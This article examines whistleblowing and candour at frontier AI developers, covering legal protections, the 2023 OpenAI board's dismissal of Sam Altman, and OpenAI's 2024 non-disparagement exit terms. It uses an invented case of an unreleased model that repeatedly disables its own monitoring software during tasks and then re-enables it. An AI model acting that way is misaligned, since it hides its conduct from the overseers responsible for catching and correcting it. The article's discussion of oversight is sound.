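# Whistleblowing and candour in frontier AI companies

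## How a safety concern gets out of an AI company, and what can stop it

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by a current or former worker at the organisation responsible, to someone who may be able to act on it. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly refers to disclosures by staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The subject drew wide attention in 2024, when current and former employees of such companies signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about the technology. It is closely tied to the companies' own candour, meaning whether they volunteer relevant facts to their boards, regulators and the public or leave employees to disclose them.

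### What only insiders can see

Most of what the public learns about AI developers' practices is what the developers choose to disclose, and employees add to it only in exceptional circumstances, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested. The report cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024. They averaged 47% for openness about the risks of their models and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce those risks.

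Outsiders can probe a model once a company releases it, but not while the company uses it only internally. The most capable models may increasingly stay internal. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. One of them called internal-only use a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

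Outsiders also don't know how carefully companies test their internal models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that these models might run with fewer safety constraints than released ones, but calls this speculative, because nobody outside the companies has the evidence to settle it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), effective oversight would require information about how a company uses its internal models, how they performed in evaluations and what incidents have occurred. This information, like the security logs, is stored on the company's own systems, where an engineer with the right permissions can read it.

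### An invented case, and the terms for it

Suppose that Ines tests models at a frontier developer. An unreleased model has been writing code for the company for two months. Going through its logs, she finds that in 9 runs out of 400 the model switched off the software that monitors it, finished its task, and switched the monitoring back on. Her manager plans to give the model wider access next week. The usual terms apply to her like this:

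| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | A current or former insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation | Ines tells a board member about the nine runs |
| Protected disclosure | A report that the law shields from retaliation because of its subject, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief | Ines reports a suspected crime to the state authorities, and the law bars the company from firing her for it |
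| Non-disclosure agreement | A contract that forbids revealing confidential information | Ines may not show the logs to a journalist |
| Non-disparagement clause | A contract term that forbids criticism, even when it is true and reveals nothing confidential | After leaving, Ines may not call the company careless, even on the strength of its own press releases |
| Retaliation | Dismissal or other harm inflicted because someone reported a concern | Her manager cuts her bonus because she wrote to the board |
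| Pretext | A stated reason for a dismissal that hides the real one | The company cites "poor communication" when it fires her for the report |
| Chilling effect | Silence among people who escaped punishment but saw or feared it | Two colleagues who found the same fault delete their draft emails |
| Candour | Volunteering the relevant truth to those entitled to it, beyond merely avoiding false statements | The chief executive tells the board about the nine runs before anyone asks |

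Scholars have disagreed about whether an internal complaint counts as whistleblowing. The definition in *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), which became the standard one, includes both internal and external reports. The paper also describes whistleblowing as "a process, rather than an event", and the whistleblower as someone who lacks the authority to stop the practice they report. Ines can't revoke the model's access herself, so she has to get somebody else to do it.

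### Six steps

First, someone has to notice a problem. Ines noticed because she had access to the logs and went looking. On another team she might have had neither the permission nor the time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* raises a more basic obstacle, which is that a company that doesn't test its internal models systematically will tend to find their faults only after something has failed.

Ines then has to conclude that the matter is serious. Nine runs in 400 could reflect a dangerous tendency in the model or a bug in the logging. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985), a survey of nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations, found that people who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it when the evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing serious. Evidence about a model's behaviour is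 often less convincing, because the odd behaviour is rare and has several possible explanations, so a colleague can talk Ines out of her worry in good faith.

Fear can stop employees from raising a concern, and much of that fear is about money and status. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from a group that campaigns for stronger protection, cites self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Foreign staff may also depend on their employer for a visa. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that there is a subtler pressure when a model launch or a rising share price rewards everybody together, because a person who holds up the launch leaves all her colleagues worse off.

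Whether someone raises a concern also depends on the team's psychological safety, which Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". On a team with this belief, Ines expects no humiliation or punishment for saying that something looks wrong. A close-knit team can lack it because cohesion can suppress disagreement, as Psych Safety notes in its summary of the study, which has the same title.

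Fear may not be the main thing that keeps people quiet, though. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% ranked whether a report would do any good among their two most important considerations, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. Federal staff in 1981 are a long way from engineers with large shareholdings, so the proportions may not carry over. The reasoning behind them does. Near and Miceli borrow from psychology the idea that people weigh each outcome by how likely and how desirable it is, which in a much simplified form gives:

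pull towards reporting = (chance of stopping the problem × how much she wants that) − (chance of retaliation × what it would cost her)

If Ines thinks the first chance is nil, a perfect law against retaliation only brings the total up to zero.

Fourth, someone has to investigate. *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a review of research on the finance industry, finds that employees usually report internally first, and that the process often stalls there because the organisation responds inadequately or retaliates. The executive who approved the model's use may also oversee the inquiry. But a company may drop a complaint without having anything to hide. Near and Miceli note that its leaders may have information the complainant lacks. For example, another team may have already traced the nine runs to a harmless script.

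If the inquiry produces no result, the fifth step is to take the concern outside the company. Ines's non-disclosure agreement is an obstacle here, and she may not know which office would take her report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside developers take their most serious findings first to a senior safety employee, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. It concedes that the steps outside the company will be hard to establish while such assessments remain voluntary.

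Finally, someone outside the company has to believe Ines. Near and Miceli open their paper with an employee who tells the press about flaws at a nuclear plant. They write that an audience might see the report as sour grapes, a technicality, or something to investigate. Ines's proof is in logs she may not lawfully share, so a regulator may have only her account to weigh against the company's. Ganz and Koch therefore want any agency that receives such reports to have access to technical AI expertise.

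A concern has to get through all six steps, so the losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the concerns reaching each step get through it. Only about 12% would then get through all six. Perfecting one step would raise that to just 17%, while bringing every step up to 90% would raise it to 53%. And if only 10% of concerns get through the investigation, no improvement to the other steps can bring the total above 10%.

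The 12% describes sound concerns that the company declines to act on. It excludes faults the company fixes at step four, which need go no further, and mistaken concerns, which ought to stop early. Several people may also see the same fault. If five people each had an independent 12% chance of getting the concern through, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 47%. With a chilling effect, their chances are no longer independent, because one visible dismissal can silence all five.

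### Leaving or speaking up

Ines could also resign. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) divided people's responses to a failing firm, organisation or country into exit, which is leaving without trying to fix it, and voice, which is speaking up to get it fixed. Loyal members are more likely to stay and speak up. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as a form of voice.

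Exit (leaving an organisation) can weaken voice (objecting in order to change it). Hirschman argued that voice is fatally weakened when an organisation's most valuable members, or a firm's most quality-conscious customers, leave. At an AI company, those members could well be the safety researchers who care most about the problem and can most easily find work elsewhere. Although each resignation makes sense for the person resigning, it leaves fewer people inside to object to the next decision.

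Hirschman later recalled assuming in his theory that exit generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty held people back, and that voice took time, effort and money. The wave of protest after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings led him to qualify the assumption about voice. The assumption about exit is also shaky for staff at AI companies, who can lose shares they have not yet earned, or the right to live in the country, by leaving.

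Leaving and speaking out, which Hirschman called exit and voice, can overlap. He thought the hippies of his day had come closer to voice than the quiet emigrants before them because they withdrew from society so conspicuously. A researcher who resigns with a public letter similarly combines the two. A non-disparagement clause separates them again by letting employees leave but not say why.

### Dangerous but legal

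Most of Ines's legal trouble arises because ordinary whistleblower law protects only reports of illegality. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal think tank LawAI, identifies a section of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for frontier AI staff, because most of the companies are headquartered there. The section forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or within the company.

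LawAI imagines internal tests showing that a model, with a little manipulation of its safeguards, gives highly effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests alerts the government. The Labor Code section does not protect that employee unless the release broke some law. Bommasani and colleagues also note that releasing a model in breach of the company's own published safety policy may be clearly risky and still violate no law.

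The narrower rule has some merit because an employer or a court can check a report of illegality against the text of a statute. A warning of danger is a forecast, and experts disagree widely about AI risks, so a law that protected every warning could turn ordinary arguments about when to launch into legal disputes. Near and Miceli drew a similar line by not counting mere suggestions for improvement as whistleblowing.

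Legislatures have still found workable tests in other fields. Illinois protects an employee's good-faith report of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, a review of research on hospitals and care, lists risks to patient safety among the kinds of wrongdoing that whistleblowing legislation covers. California has since narrowed the gap in protection for AI staff with a statute, SB 53. Any new safety duty for developers narrows it further, because a breach of that duty is a violation employees can report.

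### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate secrets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* includes among these their models and the methods of building and evaluating them, all of which represent large investments. According to LawAI, if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) by hiring one well-placed employee. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research.

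The security argument is stronger because it concerns the public as well as shareholders. A detailed public account of a model's capabilities might help criminals or a foreign government reproduce them. States may already treat internal models as intelligence targets, and an employee who copies files as evidence creates another copy for someone to steal.

US law partly addresses this difficulty by protecting disclosures to certain recipients. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret if they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The last condition leaves the earlier gap open, because Ines suspects a danger but not a violation of law. She could give her logs to an official in confidence and still not be immune.

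As a compromise, LawAI suggests protecting good-faith reports of serious danger. If companies fear for their secrets, the protection could apply only to reports made to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely. This would cover many concerns. Ines can explain that a model disables its monitoring without revealing how the company built it, and an office with proper security could receive even a test result about biological weapons. The arrangement works only if the office acts on the reports. For cases where it doesn't, Ganz and Koch would also protect public disclosure, at least when the danger is imminent and material. They acknowledge that no US law has yet gone that far.

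## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman over candour, 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted what he told it. Two of his own executives had given much of the evidence to the board, which had full authority to act on it. Four days later the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

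### Five days in November

OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered them in doing their job. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost the chairmanship of the board and quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three further departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

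Murati held the post for two days and pressed for Altman's return. Her successor was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. Around 700 employees, the great majority of the company, signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, and much of the staff threatened to leave. On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate him.

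### A board that relied on the people it supervised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across the full range of tasks, benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the non-profit's board kept control of the whole organisation. The independent directors held no shares, so a rising valuation gave them no personal reason to approve a decision without scrutiny.

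The board had six members before the dismissal. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a research centre at Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so the outsiders needed an insider's vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever gave them his.

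The outside directors also needed insiders to tell them what was going on. Sutskever gave a sworn deposition in October 2025, partly available online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He recalled seeing McCauley on the premises about as often as the board met, and didn't think Toner attended every meeting in person. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that McCauley told a court that year that the directors had little confidence in the information they received, and so could not make informed decisions about the business they were supposed to oversee.

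Directors can catch a false statement if they have another source to check it against, but an omission is harder to catch because nothing prompts them to ask about it. The board therefore needed Altman to volunteer information as well as answer its questions truthfully.

### The allegations

Most of the sworn evidence about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose to make money. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, his lawyers used the dismissal to argue that jurors should not believe Altman.

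One complaint concerned the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. McCauley testified that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch it. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her account alone would be weak evidence, but McCauley's testimony supports it on this point. It is harder to judge whether Altman's silence was misleading. Few boards approve every product, and an executive who expects a modest launch may not think it worth mentioning to the board. But OpenAI's directors had a wider job than most, because they were there to judge how the company released its technology.

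McCauley also testified that directors worried about Altman's failure to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The Standard's *Musks failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* reports that trial documents showed he had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. He had also owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund until the company ended that arrangement in 2024. Altman replied that he generally recused himself where there might be a conflict. Bret Taylor, the current chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright and had sent the board a note listing his conflicts. But Taylor joined only after Altman's return, so he can't say what the earlier directors knew.

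The allegation most directly related to safety came from Murati. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. In recorded testimony, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a model to skip that review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman allegedly misled an executive in this case, so the directors would have learned of it only if she or someone else told them.

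Finally, McCauley said Altman had lied about her. After Toner published a paper containing some implicit criticism of OpenAI's safety policy, Altman allegedly told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which was untrue. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director, had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and had at one point supported the idea.

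In video testimony, Toner declined to name one decisive incident. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she spoke of "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A pattern can be good grounds for losing trust in someone, but it is hard to describe in a press release and hard for the accused to rebut.

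Altman rejected the general charge and told the court he believed he was honest and trustworthy. When Musk's lawyer put the former directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official and a witness for Altman, said that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Altman could still have misled other people, but Achiam's testimony counts against the broadest version of the charge.

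### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

The longest set of accusations against Altman was a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three independent directors. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had already discussed these matters with the directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

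Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with Sutskever claim by claim and showed how much it relied on Murati. For example, Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it or spoke to the other people the memo named as witnesses. When asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

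The memo also has a section on the safety review, which accused Altman of lying to Murati about the view of a colleague, Jason Kwon, in connection with the model GPT-4 Turbo. This appears to be the episode Murati later described under oath. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, so his memo doesn't independently corroborate her account. He told Eddy that he had learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

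Some of what the memo called lying could also be interpreted more charitably. In one episode, Sutskever said, Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found the rival developer Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor refused. A manager who dislikes confrontation might behave like this without planning to deceive anyone, though his executives would still be unable to rely on what he told them.

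Murati's testimony in 2026 partly remedied the memo's weakness, because its main source had now spoken under oath. Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said "Not always". She also confirmed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other. A private feedback memo she wrote to Altman in September 2022 partly supports her account. In it she complained that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn". The passage describes disorder rather than dishonesty, but it shows that she was unhappy with his leadership a year before the dismissal and had told him so.

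Yet Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for dismissing him, Khaleej Times reports. She feared that the company would fall apart. The directors had relied on her evidence to dismiss Altman without getting her agreement.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself.

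According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the former directors' public statement "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. But it criticised them for acting hurriedly, without warning any of the key people in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

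The summary doesn't establish whether Altman misled the board. If the directors' statement was accurate, that may mean he lacked candour, or only that they faithfully reported what they believed. Conduct that doesn't mandate removal may still justify it. The full report or the interview notes might answer the question, but readers outside OpenAI have only a few paragraphs, approved by a board that was declaring its full confidence in Altman at the same time. When Eddy asked, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of the committee's members, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, but felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

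WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Taylor told reporters it was "simply a breakdown in trust" (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). Murati's later testimony weakens the reassurance some have taken from this, because the false statement she described was about a safety review. Both accounts can be true, since a director may think no current product is dangerous and still doubt that she would hear about one that was.

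Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement, printed in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

OpenAI announced several reforms with the summary, including a stricter policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline might help a junior engineer, but its anonymity would have protected Murati less, because her screenshots included private texts between Altman and Brockman that few other people could have supplied.

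### The 2026 verdict and the state of the evidence

The jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so it did not have to decide whether the attacks on Altman were "character assassination", as OpenAI's lead lawyer had called them.

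The remaining evidence is testimony from people with interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also has financial reasons to protect OpenAI. He told the court that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, Reuters reported in *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Damaging its chief executive months before a planned stock market listing could have cost him a lot of money. He repeated the accusation anyway, which makes it more likely that he believes it.

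Eddy's questions suggested another explanation, a struggle between factions. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder with personal ties to Anthropic's leadership. Her questioning also brought out that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the remaining directors had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy with the idea and that Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended quickly. They are weak evidence of motive because they came after the vote, when the directors suddenly had a company without a leader, but they help explain why some employees might have distrusted the board.

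Press investigations based on interviews fill many of the gaps, but they are harder to check. One report can be partly checked against Sutskever's deposition. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that Sutskever had been waiting for the board's make-up to change so that Altman could be replaced, and that he had expected employees to cheer. Sutskever, who had not spoken to the reporter, confirmed the first claim under oath but said he had expected employees to have no strong feelings either way. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman's trustworthiness, which its reporters discuss in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

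### Why the evidence came late and in secret

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he voted to do it. He did not call this planning, because for most of that time removal "didn't seem feasible". He said in his deposition that he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board eventually reached that point after a series of directors left.

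Ilya Sutskever's decision to wait fits the 1981 survey of federal employees, most of whom gave great weight to whether a report would do any good. As chief scientist, with a board seat and a fortune in shares, he had less to fear than most whistleblowers. But if he had taken his evidence to a board that sided with Altman, he would have lost credibility and warned Altman. Waiting improved the odds that someone would act. It also meant that, if he was right, the directors supervised the company on bad information for another year.

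The same reasoning led Sutskever to keep the memo from Altman. He thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions with the directors. Murati also had some reason for caution. One section of the memo was titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". This is an allegation by a colleague who relied on her account, but someone who believed it would be unlikely to take the next complaint directly to Altman.

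Secrecy protected the complaint but also weakened it, because to verify the screenshots the directors would have had to question the executives who appeared in them, any of whom could have alerted Altman. The memo suggested people for the board to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up. He thought the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. A more charitable explanation is that every extra day raised the risk of discovery. The directors announced their conclusion without a case they were ready to show, even to the interim chief executives they had appointed.

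An outside lawyer might have eased this dilemma. The directors could have commissioned a short confidential inquiry, put Altman on leave while the lawyer questioned witnesses, and heard Altman's response before voting. He might still have rallied the staff against them, but they would have had findings to counter his account, and WilmerHale's main criticisms would not have applied.

### Why the staff wanted Altman back

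OpenAI's lawyers used the letter at the trial, but it can't have been a verdict on Altman's candour, because hardly any of the signatories had seen the evidence. Someone could also think Altman a liar and still want him back. Sutskever, who had written 52 pages of the evidence, signed too, and described his signature as a "Hail Mary" to save the company from destruction, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*.

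Staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. When the board acted, a sale that would let employees cash out some of their equity was pending. OpenAI completed a deal in 2024 at a valuation of about $80 billion. For example, an engineer who expected to sell shares for $2 million and thought the company would collapse without Altman would have expected to lose most of that sum, whether or not the board was right about him. Each colleague who threatened to leave made a collapse more likely, which gave others more reason to sign.

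Microsoft's plan to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary made the threat to leave believable. People who leave a firm in protest usually give up their salary and colleagues. OpenAI's employees could expect to keep both, so leaving, or merely threatening to, became a very powerful way to voice their objections with little personal sacrifice.

Nobody has measured how much the money mattered compared with loyalty, fear for the mission or bewilderment at an unexplained decision. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about his own equity that weekend. Some of those who signed surely believed that the board had wronged Altman, a reasonable belief given the evidence the board had provided.

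The three independent directors had no shares, so the pending sale put no pressure on them. Sutskever recalled a meeting where executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would betray its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A director of a non-profit founded to benefit humanity could defend that position in principle. But the board needed several hundred shareholding employees to stay, and they had just told it that they might leave.

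## Contracts that forbid criticism: OpenAI in 2024 and Google DeepMind in 2026

On 17 May 2024, six months after most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that the company's exit papers banned former employees from ever criticising the company and put their equity at risk if they refused to sign. In October 2026, staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, found a lifelong ban on criticism in their contracts. No published account says the DeepMind ban put equity at risk, but employees said it still frightened people.

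### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

Technology companies often pay employees largely in equity. Business Insider notes that equity can make up most of an employee's pay, in return for a lower starting salary. OpenAI granted equity as units, which resemble shares. Employees earn the units gradually, and a unit is called vested once it has been earned. At most companies, employees own their vested shares for good.

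In its separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees who held vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep the units, according to the blogger Hasnain, who copied the passage from Vox. A release of claims is a promise not to sue the employer over anything that happened during the job. Companies often ask departing employees for one and usually pay extra for it, whereas OpenAI was offering units that employees had already earned.

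The agreement also covered far more than lawsuits. According to Piper's description, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it contained a non-disclosure clause and a lifelong non-disparagement clause, and a former employee could breach the non-disclosure agreement just by acknowledging it. Futurism reported that former employees could lose all their vested equity if they declined to sign, or if they signed and later broke the terms.

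Employees who signed could therefore still lose the money. An employee might sign in 2024, keep units worth $2 million, and learn of something alarming in 2030. If the units had risen to $20 million by then, she would put that whole sum at risk by criticising the company. Former staff would have more to lose by speaking as OpenAI became more powerful.

The ban on mentioning the agreement hid all of this from outsiders. A journalist may reasonably assume that a safety researcher who leaves a company and says nothing has nothing to say. A researcher bound by the agreement couldn't correct that assumption, because even saying "I signed something" would have been a breach. The ban also made it harder for someone about to join OpenAI to find out what leaving would involve.

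Vox reported that OpenAI's documents also gave it the power to block former employees from selling their units. The company wasn't listed on a stock exchange, so employees could sell units only when it arranged or allowed a sale, like the one pending when the board dismissed Altman. A former employee who was blocked would still own the units but couldn't turn them into cash.

AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) summarises Vox's finding that departing OpenAI employees had to sign fairly quickly or face the threat to their equity. Sixty days is enough time to find a lawyer, though not a generous amount for someone also starting a new job. The bigger difficulty is that employees had to permanently give up the right to criticise OpenAI before they could know what they might want to criticise.

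### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders and their ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly.

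If he signed, he would keep the money for as long as he kept quiet. If he refused, he could say what he thought, within his ordinary duty to protect confidential information, and OpenAI might cancel the units. How much that cost him depended on how likely he thought cancellation was:

expected cost of refusing = chance of cancellation × value of the units

At a 50% chance, the expected cost of refusing was about $1 million, and at 5% it was still $100,000. Those percentages are only illustrations, but even the lower one makes it expensive to keep the right to criticise a former employer, and other people get most of the benefit of the criticism. Someone with children or debts could share all of Kokotajlo's worries and still sign.

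Kokotajlo could have signed the agreement and later asked a court to strike it down, and he would have had a decent argument. Contract law generally requires each side to give something in return for the other's promise, and OpenAI was giving departing employees only what they already owned. The company could have replied that the equity units had been conditional from the start. But agreeing to sign a "release of claims" in the future doesn't obviously mean agreeing to lifelong silence. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual", though that doesn't necessarily make it illegal. To find out, Kokotajlo would have had to sue a much richer opponent, possibly with most of his wealth tied up in the case.

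Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. In June 2024 he signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the signatories also accused OpenAI of using aggressive tactics, including the non-disparagement agreements, to keep workers quiet.

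Kokotajlo's case is a poor guide to how often the agreements kept people silent. The public knows about him because he refused to sign, and the people who did sign had promised not to mention the agreement.

### What Altman knew

Altman responded on X the day after the first story, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and offered to fix the agreement of any former employee who was worried about it.

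Four days later Vox published company documents that made this harder to believe. Business Insider reported that they included incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman. According to Gizmodo, Vox drew on hundreds of leaked documents that revealed a pattern of high-pressure tactics. Gizmodo also reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.

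A signature alone is fairly weak evidence of knowledge. Chief executives sign many legal papers they haven't read closely. Altman may well have signed the incorporation documents without knowing how the staff who handled departures were using the power they contained to cancel equity. His denial could be accurate in that narrow sense.

The letter to leavers, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, is harder to explain in this way because the condition is in plain English. In a message to employees that also leaked to Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote, "The team did catch this ~month ago." He took the blame for the delay. If his timing is right, some people at OpenAI knew about the problem weeks before the public did, but the message doesn't show when Altman learned of it.

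Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity may be true, but it reveals little about whether the threat worked. The company would have cancelled nothing whether the provision was a forgotten leftover or nearly every departing employee had read it, believed it and signed. Kokotajlo's case is useful because he refused to sign, though even he had no way of knowing in advance what OpenAI would do.

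The board had dismissed Altman the previous autumn for a lack of candour, and this episode bears on the same complaint. He disclosed the provision only after a reporter had. The reading most favourable to him is that he didn't know the terms on which his own researchers were leaving, which would have made it hard for him to notice that they had stopped talking.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

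In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy upheld the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

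The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC adopted the rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues credit the SEC's rulemaking under that act with finally targeting the methods companies used to buy silence.

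The SEC doesn't have to show that a contract stopped anyone from reporting to it. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form warning witnesses in internal inquiries that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the form had stopped, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. In 2023 it penalised Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over its separation agreements, so OpenAI couldn't have used being privately held as a defence.

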